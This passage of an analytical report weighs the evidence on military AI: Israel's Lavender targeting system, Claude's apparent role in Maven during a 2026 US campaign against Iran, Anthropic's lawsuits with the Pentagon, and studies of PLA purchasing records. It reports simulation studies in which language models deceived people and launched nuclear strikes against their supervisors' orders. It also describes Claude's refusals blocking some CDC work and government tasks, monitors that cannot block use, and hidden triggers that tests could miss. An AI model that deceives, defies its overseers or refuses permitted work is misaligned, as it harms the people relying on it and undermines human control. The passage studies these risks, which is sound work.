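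If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7 and 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on the full list. The changing threshold is probably a bigger problem than the sample size. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and that 37,000 was the peak. A lower threshold adds people with lower scores, and the software would normally be wrong about a larger share of them. If the list had 20,000 people when staff took their sample, with 10 percent wrong, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 more, with 30 percent wrong, the full list would have 7,100 wrong entries, or 19 percent. Nobody has published the thresholds or the size of the list on each date, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

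It would also be a mistake to read 3,700 as the number of people the army killed in error, because it didn't bomb everyone on the list. In other ways the figure leaves out a lot of harm:

- Staff sampled only people whom Lavender had marked, so the check couldn't find militants it had missed.
- A correct entry could still lead to the wrong person. B. said that a target might have given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes.
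- Officers sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't inside.
- The rate doesn't count relatives and neighbours. A strike that kills one correctly identified militant and ten members of his family contains no error by this measure.

An auditor could settle most of this with the right records. To assess the check itself, the auditor would need to know which names were in the sample, how and when staff drew it, what definition they worked from, whether they could see Lavender's scores, and what evidence they used. Dated copies of the list, with the threshold in force, would show whether the result still held later. Finding missed militants would take a second sample, of people the software hadn't marked. To trace an error to a death, the auditor would need to match each entry to the approving officer's log, the phone, the house, the strike and whatever the army learned afterwards. The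 logs would have to be trustworthy, which is why some researchers propose tamper-evident records of human decisions.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. Measuring the error rate requires less access. An examiner with a security clearance could recheck a few hundred names and publish a single percentage, along with the definition used to calculate it.

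### Which conclusions depend on the details

Legal and technical researchers began using the reports almost immediately. Suchman, who studies technology and warfare, based an essay for the AI Now Institute on the investigation of the Gospel. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compared the military's account with the journalists' and analysed Lavender as supervised classification, a standard technique in which software learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law.

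That last finding depends on much of the leaked account being true. If Lavender is only a database and analysts examine every target properly, there is no scoring system to condemn. The analysis of Lavender as a classifier would also fail, though the lecture at Tel Aviv University suggests that the army had at least built a system of that kind.

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. Approving a name after twenty seconds would therefore be just as concerning if Lavender were an ordinary database as if it were a neural network. The concern depends on whether the officers described the checks accurately. If analysts examined each person independently, there would be much less reason for concern, even if the software was often wrong.

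In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, +972 Magazine writer Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) relies mostly on the army's own announcements. He cites its figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, or roughly three times the daily rate of 2014. He argues that when officers can approve targets in seconds and by the thousand, a human signature on each strike reveals little about who dies. This seems right as a point about oversight, because even if every individual approval looked reasonable, an auditor would have to look at the totals to find a 10 percent error rate.

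He also argues that Israel couldn't have killed on this scale without AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. No published figure shows how many of the 15,000 targets came from software. His opening anecdote also partly undermines the claim. According to Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Netanyahu two days into the war that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have bombed just as heavily without a list. The software may have mattered more for making the strikes look legally justified, as Ben Daniel also says.

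Some research draws on more than the leaks. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender, the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and a tool for monitoring evacuations through mobile phones, and concluded that all four relied on faulty data or inexact approximations. Its analysis of the evacuation tool used data that the military had put online, apparently by mistake, in the source code of a public website. Anyone who saved a copy of the data could check that analysis, which found phone locations too imprecise to inform military decisions. Human Rights Watch had sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no answer.

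The reports are more useful to technical researchers as a threat model, which only has to be plausible, than as a source of measurements. In this threat model, developers train software on loose labels, commanders lower the threshold when targets run short, and reviewers check something that can't reveal the resulting errors. Researchers can test each step on civilian data, for instance by measuring how many mistakes volunteers catch when they have 20 seconds per case. That would be worth doing even if no Israeli officer ever worked this way, but it wouldn't show how many people in Gaza the army wrongly marked.

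### Disclosures by cloud suppliers

In 2025 some evidence came from companies that supply the Israeli military. Microsoft said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and that officers had used it to research bombing targets.

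Microsoft opened another review. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence for parts of the report, including the defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and had switched off some services for a unit within the ministry. He didn't mention Lavender. Because Microsoft had examined its own business records and not the customer's data, it could confirm that the ministry used the storage and AI services, but not whether anyone had chosen a target with them.

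This is still one of the better confirmations in the case, because the records belonged to a company outside the Israeli state. It also required a leak, since the earlier review had found nothing and the later one started from journalists' claims about a particular unit and archive.

Microsoft could act partly because its terms of service ban mass surveillance of civilians. Google and Amazon, which supply the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus, may be less able to do so. In October 2025, +972 Magazine reported that both had agreed to disregard their own terms of service to win the contract, and to secretly warn Israel if a foreign court demanded its data. The companies denied evading legal orders.

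### Anonymous officers as witnesses

The largest body of new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, produced by the Guardian, that won a prize at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. The title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that the testimonies show that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The film uses interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence personnel, whose testimonies the army rejected, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026).

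Critics say these witnesses saw too little. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs to decisions that other people made. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That doubt is reasonable for intelligence staff, who may not see what air force officers and military lawyers do later. The Jerusalem Post reported, again without naming its sources, that such officials take part in targeting and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. But diverting a missile to spare bystanders doesn't establish whether the intended target is a militant, so the criticism is stronger against claims about civilian casualties than against claims about mistaken identity.

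A grudge is unlikely to explain the officers' testimony, because remorseful and unapologetic officers describe the same practice. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Abraham said his sources fall into two groups. Some believe they committed crimes and want Israelis to know, while others see nothing wrong with what they did and talk when a curious Israeli phones them. B. belongs at least partly with the second group, since he said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. But the same reporter found both groups and chose what to quote. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't tell whether some of the six officers from 2024 are among the 24 in the film.

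The military complained that it couldn't answer specific allegations because the filmmakers hadn't shown it the film. That's a fair objection, and outsiders are in a similar position because they can't re-interview the witnesses.

Speaking has also become more dangerous. *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* (Yehoshua, 2026) reported that by mid-September 2026 the military was investigating the testimony from Unit 8200 and possible leaks of classified material, and wanted help from Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. *Netanyahu demands criminal probe into Israeli soldiers featured in Gaza documentary* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that in October Netanyahu wrote to the heads of the military and Shin Bet and to the attorney general, telling them to identify everyone who took part in the documentary and calling for prosecutions for security offences and criminal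 defamation. Officers who still talk will probably protect themselves by leaving out dates, units and software versions, which an auditor would need to check an error rate.

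## A commercial AI model on classified networks: Claude in the 2026 Iran campaign

The soldiers who described Israel's targeting software spoke anonymously and now risk prosecution. Anonymous sources also gave the first accounts of how the US military used Claude, a commercial AI model, in its 2026 war with Iran. Firmer evidence then came from officials who were proud of the software, and from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Claude's developer, the American company Anthropic. Claude is a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks.

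The bombing began on 28 February 2026, according to *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (CENTCOM, 2026), a press release from US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Central Command's planners used Maven Smart System, a platform with Claude running inside it.

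### What Maven does

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a map that combines information from many sources, including 179 in Central Command's version in 2024. When an image-recognition model finds a possible target in drone or satellite footage, a yellow box appears around it. An officer can use the same program to select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

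Maven did much of this before it included a language model. Claude was added through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that lets officers ask questions in ordinary language, work through documents and build automated assistants. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks this way. By September 2026, every US combatant command used Maven, and the Pentagon also used it for logistics and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

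### What officials confirmed and what rests on unnamed sources

The Wall Street Journal reported within days that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with Maven, that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to select and rank targets in real time (republished in The News International, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*). US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, Oninvest's summary of the Post's report, states that the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates during the planning phase.

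On the record, officials talked about Maven much more than about Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, spoke in March of "a variety of advanced AI tools". Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May that US forces had used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets. The Pentagon declined to give the outlet specific examples from the war. Official confirmation that the military used Claude in operations came from a federal appeals court. In an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court wrote that the department had begun using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024.

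It's well established that the military used Maven heavily in Iran and that Claude was available in it, but what Claude did there is less clear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helped other parts of Maven work together and didn't recommend targets directly. This could be compatible with the Post's account, which says "the system" suggested targets but doesn't identify which component did so. The distinction may also matter less than it seems. If other software finds 500 possible targets and Claude summarises and ranks them, Claude still influences which ones an officer looks at first.

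Some outsiders inferred how Claude was used from what Maven can do. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, noted that Maven lets users query operational data through a language model and concluded that analysts had "highly likely" used Claude to detect patterns and give guidance. That's a sensible inference about how people use such software, but it isn't evidence of what anyone did on a particular day.

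In June, Stanley told a court in a sworn statement that a version of Elon Musk's Grok model was running in Maven. The statement supported a Musk-run company in a Mississippi lawsuit over its gas turbines. Common Dreams reported that Grok had "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. But in the passage that eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes, Stanley credits Maven with enabling the strikes and separately praises the efficiency that Grok brought. According to a CSIS analysis written after the war began, Claude had powered Maven's language-model features up to the time of writing. Claude was therefore probably the model in use in the war's first four days, but Stanley's statement doesn't settle it.

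The most detailed figures the Pentagon released are about volume. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425 percent, which would put the earlier peak at roughly 440 million. Over a month, classified "usage" by some other measure rose by only 89 percent. Perhaps officers were giving the models much longer documents or running automated assistants, or perhaps the two measures count different things. Neither measure shows how many tokens were used for targeting and how many for summarizing supply reports.

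### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people. The building had once belonged to the military base next to it but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

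Klare says AI's role in the strike is unclear. In his account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people hadn't supervised adequately. He also cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both could be true, because software that ranks entries from a database will pass on an outdated one. Defense One argues that Maven let planners move faster than they could check the data. That's plausible, though armies made this kind of mistake long before AI. An investigator could test Defense One's claim with the history of the database entry, a log of what the software recommended, and a record of how long each person spent reviewing it.

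### What each link in the chain can see

Anthropic's technical role largely ends once it delivers a trained Claude model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. In its lawsuit against the Pentagon, the company submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model after deployment and can't view the military's prompts. The government didn't rebut this evidence, and the judge treated these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't directly see how officers use the answers, so it learns about outcomes from the news or from what customers choose to tell it.

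Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military approves it, so Amazon probably knows which version is running, and it presumably measures how much computing Maven uses. Microsoft used such business records to confirm part of the reporting on Israel's Unit 8200. A company that hosts classified systems is unlikely to see more than that, and secrecy rules might stop it from publishing even a bill showing a sudden jump in use.

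Palantir's software handles both the prompts sent to Claude and the answers. It also contains strike orders and damage assessments, so it could in principle link a question to Claude with a strike a few hours later. If the software keeps suitable logs, an outsider with access to them could check how often officers followed Claude's suggestions. Clearances and contract terms determine whether any Palantir employee may read those records, and the detailed documentation that CSIS saw is unpublished.

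Officers at Central Command see their own prompts and the answers, and some of them watch the strikes through drones and satellites. They don't see how Anthropic trained the model, and they may know little about who was inside a building, as at Minab. Classification also divides information within the military, so an analyst who asked the model about a target may not have clearance to learn what happened to it.

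### Enforcing a usage policy without seeing the use

A usage policy lists what a developer forbids its customers to do. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial policy because it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but both bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

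If an officer connected Claude to an armed drone and let it choose targets without anyone's approval, Anthropic would get no alert. If an employee heard a rumour, the company would have to ask someone with access, and even asking was risky. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials cited an incident involving Claude's use in the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, as a flashpoint in the dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

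Before delivering a model, a developer can also train it to refuse certain requests. The developer doesn't need to see how the model is used for this to work, but the model has to judge requests mostly from what the user gives it. A request to rank 40 vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking or a missile will fly at the first vehicle on it. Mass surveillance might consist of a million requests that each look like an ordinary question about one person. Refusals can also stop legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem that Anthropic and its partners then fixed.

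An inspector with the right clearance could sample Palantir's logs and tell Anthropic only whether the military had kept to the two limits, so the company would learn nothing about targets. But the inspector would still need to know how officers acted on Claude's answers, and the Pentagon would have to agree to the inspection.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The two sides began to disagree that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on autonomous warfare and one on surveillance.

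On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the department's AI contracts in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the name the administration now uses for the Defense Department. The strategy calls for models without usage-policy limits on lawful military applications and directs officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence.

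Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The attack on Iran started within hours, and the military used Claude in it even though military leaders had just called the model a security risk.

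The Pentagon argues partly that a supplier shouldn't add its own limits to what the law allows, because the president and the defense secretary answer to voters and to the law, and a company doesn't. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, also argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later told the court that the company expected the department to phone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. According to the Inquirer, officials told a related story about missile defence, but an Anthropic spokesperson called it "patently false" and said the company had agreed to Claude's use for missile defence.

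Anthropic's case was mostly about what Claude can do. Amodei wrote that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it wasn't second-guessing how the military conducts operations. Anthropic thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

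Anthropic's argument about reliability is empirical, and good test results could settle much of it. The argument about law is harder to settle. "Any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. But it would also be strange for each AI company to set its own rules for the military, particularly if the companies disagreed. Congress could resolve this by writing limits into statute, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

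### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon issued two formal designations in March under different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, a district judge blocked the measures before her in March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism and had misused the law on supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She also noted that Michael had written to Amodei about a contract the day after the formal designation, saying "I think we are very close here", and that the government was discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

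A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges didn't think the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and they left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

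The facts the two courts emphasised are compatible. Anthropic can't access or change a model after delivering it, but the model still reflects the company's decisions in training. In California, the government had moved from claiming that Anthropic could control a model remotely to claiming that it might secretly alter one before delivery. Such a change could go undetected, because tests can miss a behaviour that only a rare input triggers. But the same concern applies to other suppliers, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining question was whether the government trusted Anthropic.

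The appeals court's decision still stands, so the military and its contractors may not use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

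The lawsuit was a rare source of information for researchers. Anthropic's lack of access to prompts, the unreadable risk scores and the division of work in testing all became public because the company had to prove its claims to a judge. If the two sides had reached a deal in early March, outsiders might not know any of this.

### Other suppliers' terms and the contracts behind them

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work on the day of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the following Monday that the company "shouldn't have rushed" it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The California court's order mentions a "safety layer" in that deal only because Amodei had dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Google and SpaceX have also agreed to supply models for classified networks. If the Pentagon followed its own strategy, all these contracts let it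 use the models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's statement to Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns is consistent with this. But a company could accept a clause allowing any lawful use and still train its model to refuse some tasks, or keep its own staff involved in the deployment, and how much the contracts differ would depend on these details.

The Pentagon increased the number of AI developers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They argue that the department hasn't expanded its capacity to evaluate models at the same rate. The January strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and created a board that can waive testing and contracting requirements not set by statute. The department missed its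 July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects and has made no statement about their status. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI, but named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it.

In *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Ayoub (2026) describes the Pentagon as spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technology at "breakneck speed". Ayoub warns that without oversight and safeguards, military AI could endanger civil liberties and lives.

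Spending records reveal little about Claude's role in the campaign. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven Smart System and a second battle-management system combined. Claude reached Maven through Palantir, so someone who looked up Anthropic's own $200 million agreement would miss that route. In March the Pentagon decided to make Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own budget line. This should make the spending easier to trace, though it won't show which model an officer consulted.

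### Testing public models in simulated crises

Researchers who can't examine the deployed system can test a public model in an invented crisis and ask whether the results apply to the deployed one. The best-known early example is a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national leaders. After the leaders chose their actions, another model described the consequences, and the leaders responded. Only some of the countries had nuclear weapons, so power was unequal. The leaders chose peaceful actions more often than they escalated, but the rare extreme cases were worrying.

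In 2025, Xu and colleagues ran simulations with 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being instructed to. Better reasoning didn't reduce the risk. In some cases a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders. Such disobedience is arguably more relevant to military use than escalation in general, because armed forces depend on obedience.

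There are several reasons not to read these results as predictions about Maven. The models in the experiments played heads of state. According to public accounts, Claude in Maven was closer to an analyst's assistant, and six planning stages involving people, including a lawyer, came between a commander's request and an order to attack. Claude Gov has fewer safeguards around it than the commercial product, and its refusals may differ, so a public model could be more or less cautious than the military one. By the time of the Iran campaign, newer models had also replaced most of the 12 models tested.

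The simulations do show that training a model to be polite to office workers doesn't guarantee restraint in a crisis. They also show that average behaviour is a poor guide to a heavily used system. If every exchange with Maven's language models took 1,000 tokens, 20 billion tokens a day would be 20 million exchanges, and a failure that happened once in a million exchanges would happen 20 times a day. Researchers doing a few thousand runs in a laboratory would probably never see it.

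Researchers would learn more about Maven by testing for more ordinary failures. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those results date from 2025, and they are weak evidence of how a model performs when it can consult documents and databases. To imitate the mistake at Minab more closely, researchers could give a current public model a list of 200 buildings with ten outdated entries, along with recent reports that contradict those ten. They could count how many of the ten the model flags, and then how many a person catches after reading the model's summary with 30 seconds to decide.

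According to the California court's order, the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compares its answers with people's. It could publish the broad types of task and the scores without revealing any targets. Researchers could then check whether public models get similar scores on the same types of task.

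## China's military AI, studied through purchasing records

Anthropic's lawsuit and GAO's audits revealed some facts about the Pentagon's AI. Outsiders have no comparable sources on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But the PLA advertises many of its purchases online so that Chinese companies can bid. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, have collected tens of thousands of these notices to find out what the PLA is buying.

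A request for proposals is evidence of what a military unit wants. A later award notice names the winner and often gives the price. Researchers combine these notices with academic papers and patents, which show what military engineers are working on, and with company records, which show who owns a supplier.

### From notices to a data set

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) started with 66,207 notices that the PLA and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced the winner of a contract for equipment, including software. The team searched the public awards among these for 14 Chinese keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches, of which 180 had nothing to do with AI. "Learning" turned up military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" turned up drilling equipment.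 Removing the unrelated matches left 343 AI contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

The manual check could remove false matches, but it couldn't recover AI contracts that the keywords had missed. Some project titles are ambiguous and the notices contain little technical detail, so the team counted most things described as "intelligent" as AI. An off-the-shelf drone counted even if a person flew it by remote control.

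McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also used a language model. They picked out candidate notices with a much longer list of keywords, then classified each one both by searching its title for further keywords and by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini whether the notice fitted a written definition of AI-related. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. This left 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024.

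This saves a lot of labour, but no one reviews a notice that both methods get wrong. Such errors are quite likely because the title keywords include general words such as "data", "server" and "simulation", and the definition covers hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI. An ordinary server could therefore pass both tests.

Researchers may then sort the contracts by purpose. Fedasiuk and colleagues assigned each of theirs to one of seven uses or to "other", then compared their labels with those of Elicit, an AI research assistant trained on some of the same labels. The two sets matched in 50 percent of cases. One team member then reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, which raised the match to 62 percent. The team kept its own labels for the roughly 130 contracts still in dispute. Part of the rise came from changes made after seeing Elicit's answers, so 62 percent isn't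 an independent measure of accuracy. This level of agreement is a reason to trust the broad ranking of uses more than any exact share.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the newest of the three studies, does not count requests by use because some of the documents were too vague and others covered several tasks at once.

McFaul and colleagues checked the websites and business registrations of all 439 organisations that had won at least two contracts. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, which left 338 organisations. They then sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report state ownership.

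The last category depends on what companies choose to disclose. iFlytek Digital, the nontraditional vendor with the most contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group. McFaul and colleagues expect that many companies in this category have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the category is a poor measure of independence from the government.

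The researchers also checked a subset of the language model's work by hand. Readers can check some of the arithmetic. The study reports that AI awards rose by 16 percent from the last eight months of 2023 to the same months of 2024, but its counts of 1,039 and 1,249 give a rise of 20 percent.

### What the PLA was buying, and from whom

Of the 343 AI contracts in 2020, the largest group, 121, was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, mostly drones. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The 205 contracts with a listed price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million. One unit paid about $900,000 for "drone swarm targets", though Fedasiuk and colleagues couldn't tell from the contract what the exercise using them would look like. Only 8 percent of the 273 suppliers they identified were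 on US sanctions or export-control lists.

These findings are now mostly of historical interest, since they predate the spread of large language models. The 2025 study is better evidence about suppliers. Of the 338 organisations it examined, 243 were nontraditional vendors, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. State-owned enterprises won more money, $243 million against $101 million, because their average contract was over four times as large. The study can therefore be cited both for the view that private companies are transforming China's defence industry, based on the number of contracts, and for the view that little has changed, based on their value.

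The study's figures on competition are less informative than they look because each notice names at most three bidders. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were named as bidders, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. But if ten companies compete and the seven unnamed losers are mostly small private firms, the true success rate of nontraditional vendors is much lower.

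Supplier names are probably the most useful part of these records, because a university or government abroad can check a possible partner against them. An Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese universities rated East China Normal University "low risk", but the university won five AI contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, the latter university's military work included tracking fast-moving targets and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

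Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 PLA purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024. Some units wanted decision-support systems that would use news and social media to predict political unrest. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines, and others were for tools to make or detect deepfakes. The team found no request for a major weapons system. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas and expected some to fail.

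Papers and patents sometimes show how engineers build a system, which purchasing notices rarely do. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own. This technique, called distillation, can produce a small specialised model that runs on local computers. A paper can show that a laboratory distilled a model once, but a combat unit may never have received it.

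Fedasiuk and colleagues found 343 AI awards in about eight months of 2020, and McFaul and colleagues found 1,249 in eight months of 2024. These counts aren't directly comparable because the later study used far more keywords and a different definition. State-owned companies, which did much of the buying in the earlier data, also appear less often as buyers in the later data. Purchases may well have grown, but we can't tell by how much from these two counts.

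### How missing contracts bias an estimate

The 2020 data allow a rough estimate of how secrecy might affect the results. Fedasiuk and colleagues' table of notices lists 18,573 public awards (their text gives 18,354), 2,127 marked confidential, and 386 marked secret. The team excluded the 2,513 classified awards, 12 percent of the total, from its search for AI.

If AI made up the same share of classified awards as of public ones, the team missed only about 46 AI contracts, and 1.9 percent is still a good estimate of AI's share of all awards. If AI instead made up 10 percent of classified awards, the team missed 251 of 594 AI contracts, or 42 percent, and AI's share of all awards was 2.8 percent.

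The mix of uses would also change, because the PLA has little reason to classify software that predicts when a truck will break down. If none of the 251 missing contracts were for maintenance and logistics, that category's share would fall from 11 percent to about 6 percent. Public records would then overstate how much of the PLA's AI is for routine support work.

Spending estimates can be off by much more. At the average listed price, the 343 public contracts were worth about $82 million. If the 251 classified contracts averaged $5 million, they were worth about $1.26 billion, and the public records covered only 6 percent of total spending on these contracts. The 10 percent and the $5 million are hypothetical, but nothing in the public records rules them out. The PLA may also have made purchases without posting any notice, which the 12 percent doesn't include.

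The 2,513 classified notices all had titles, so researchers could narrow this down a little by searching those titles for the same keywords. The result would be rough, since a secret project may have a title chosen to reveal nothing, but a much higher share of matches than in the public notices would be a useful warning.

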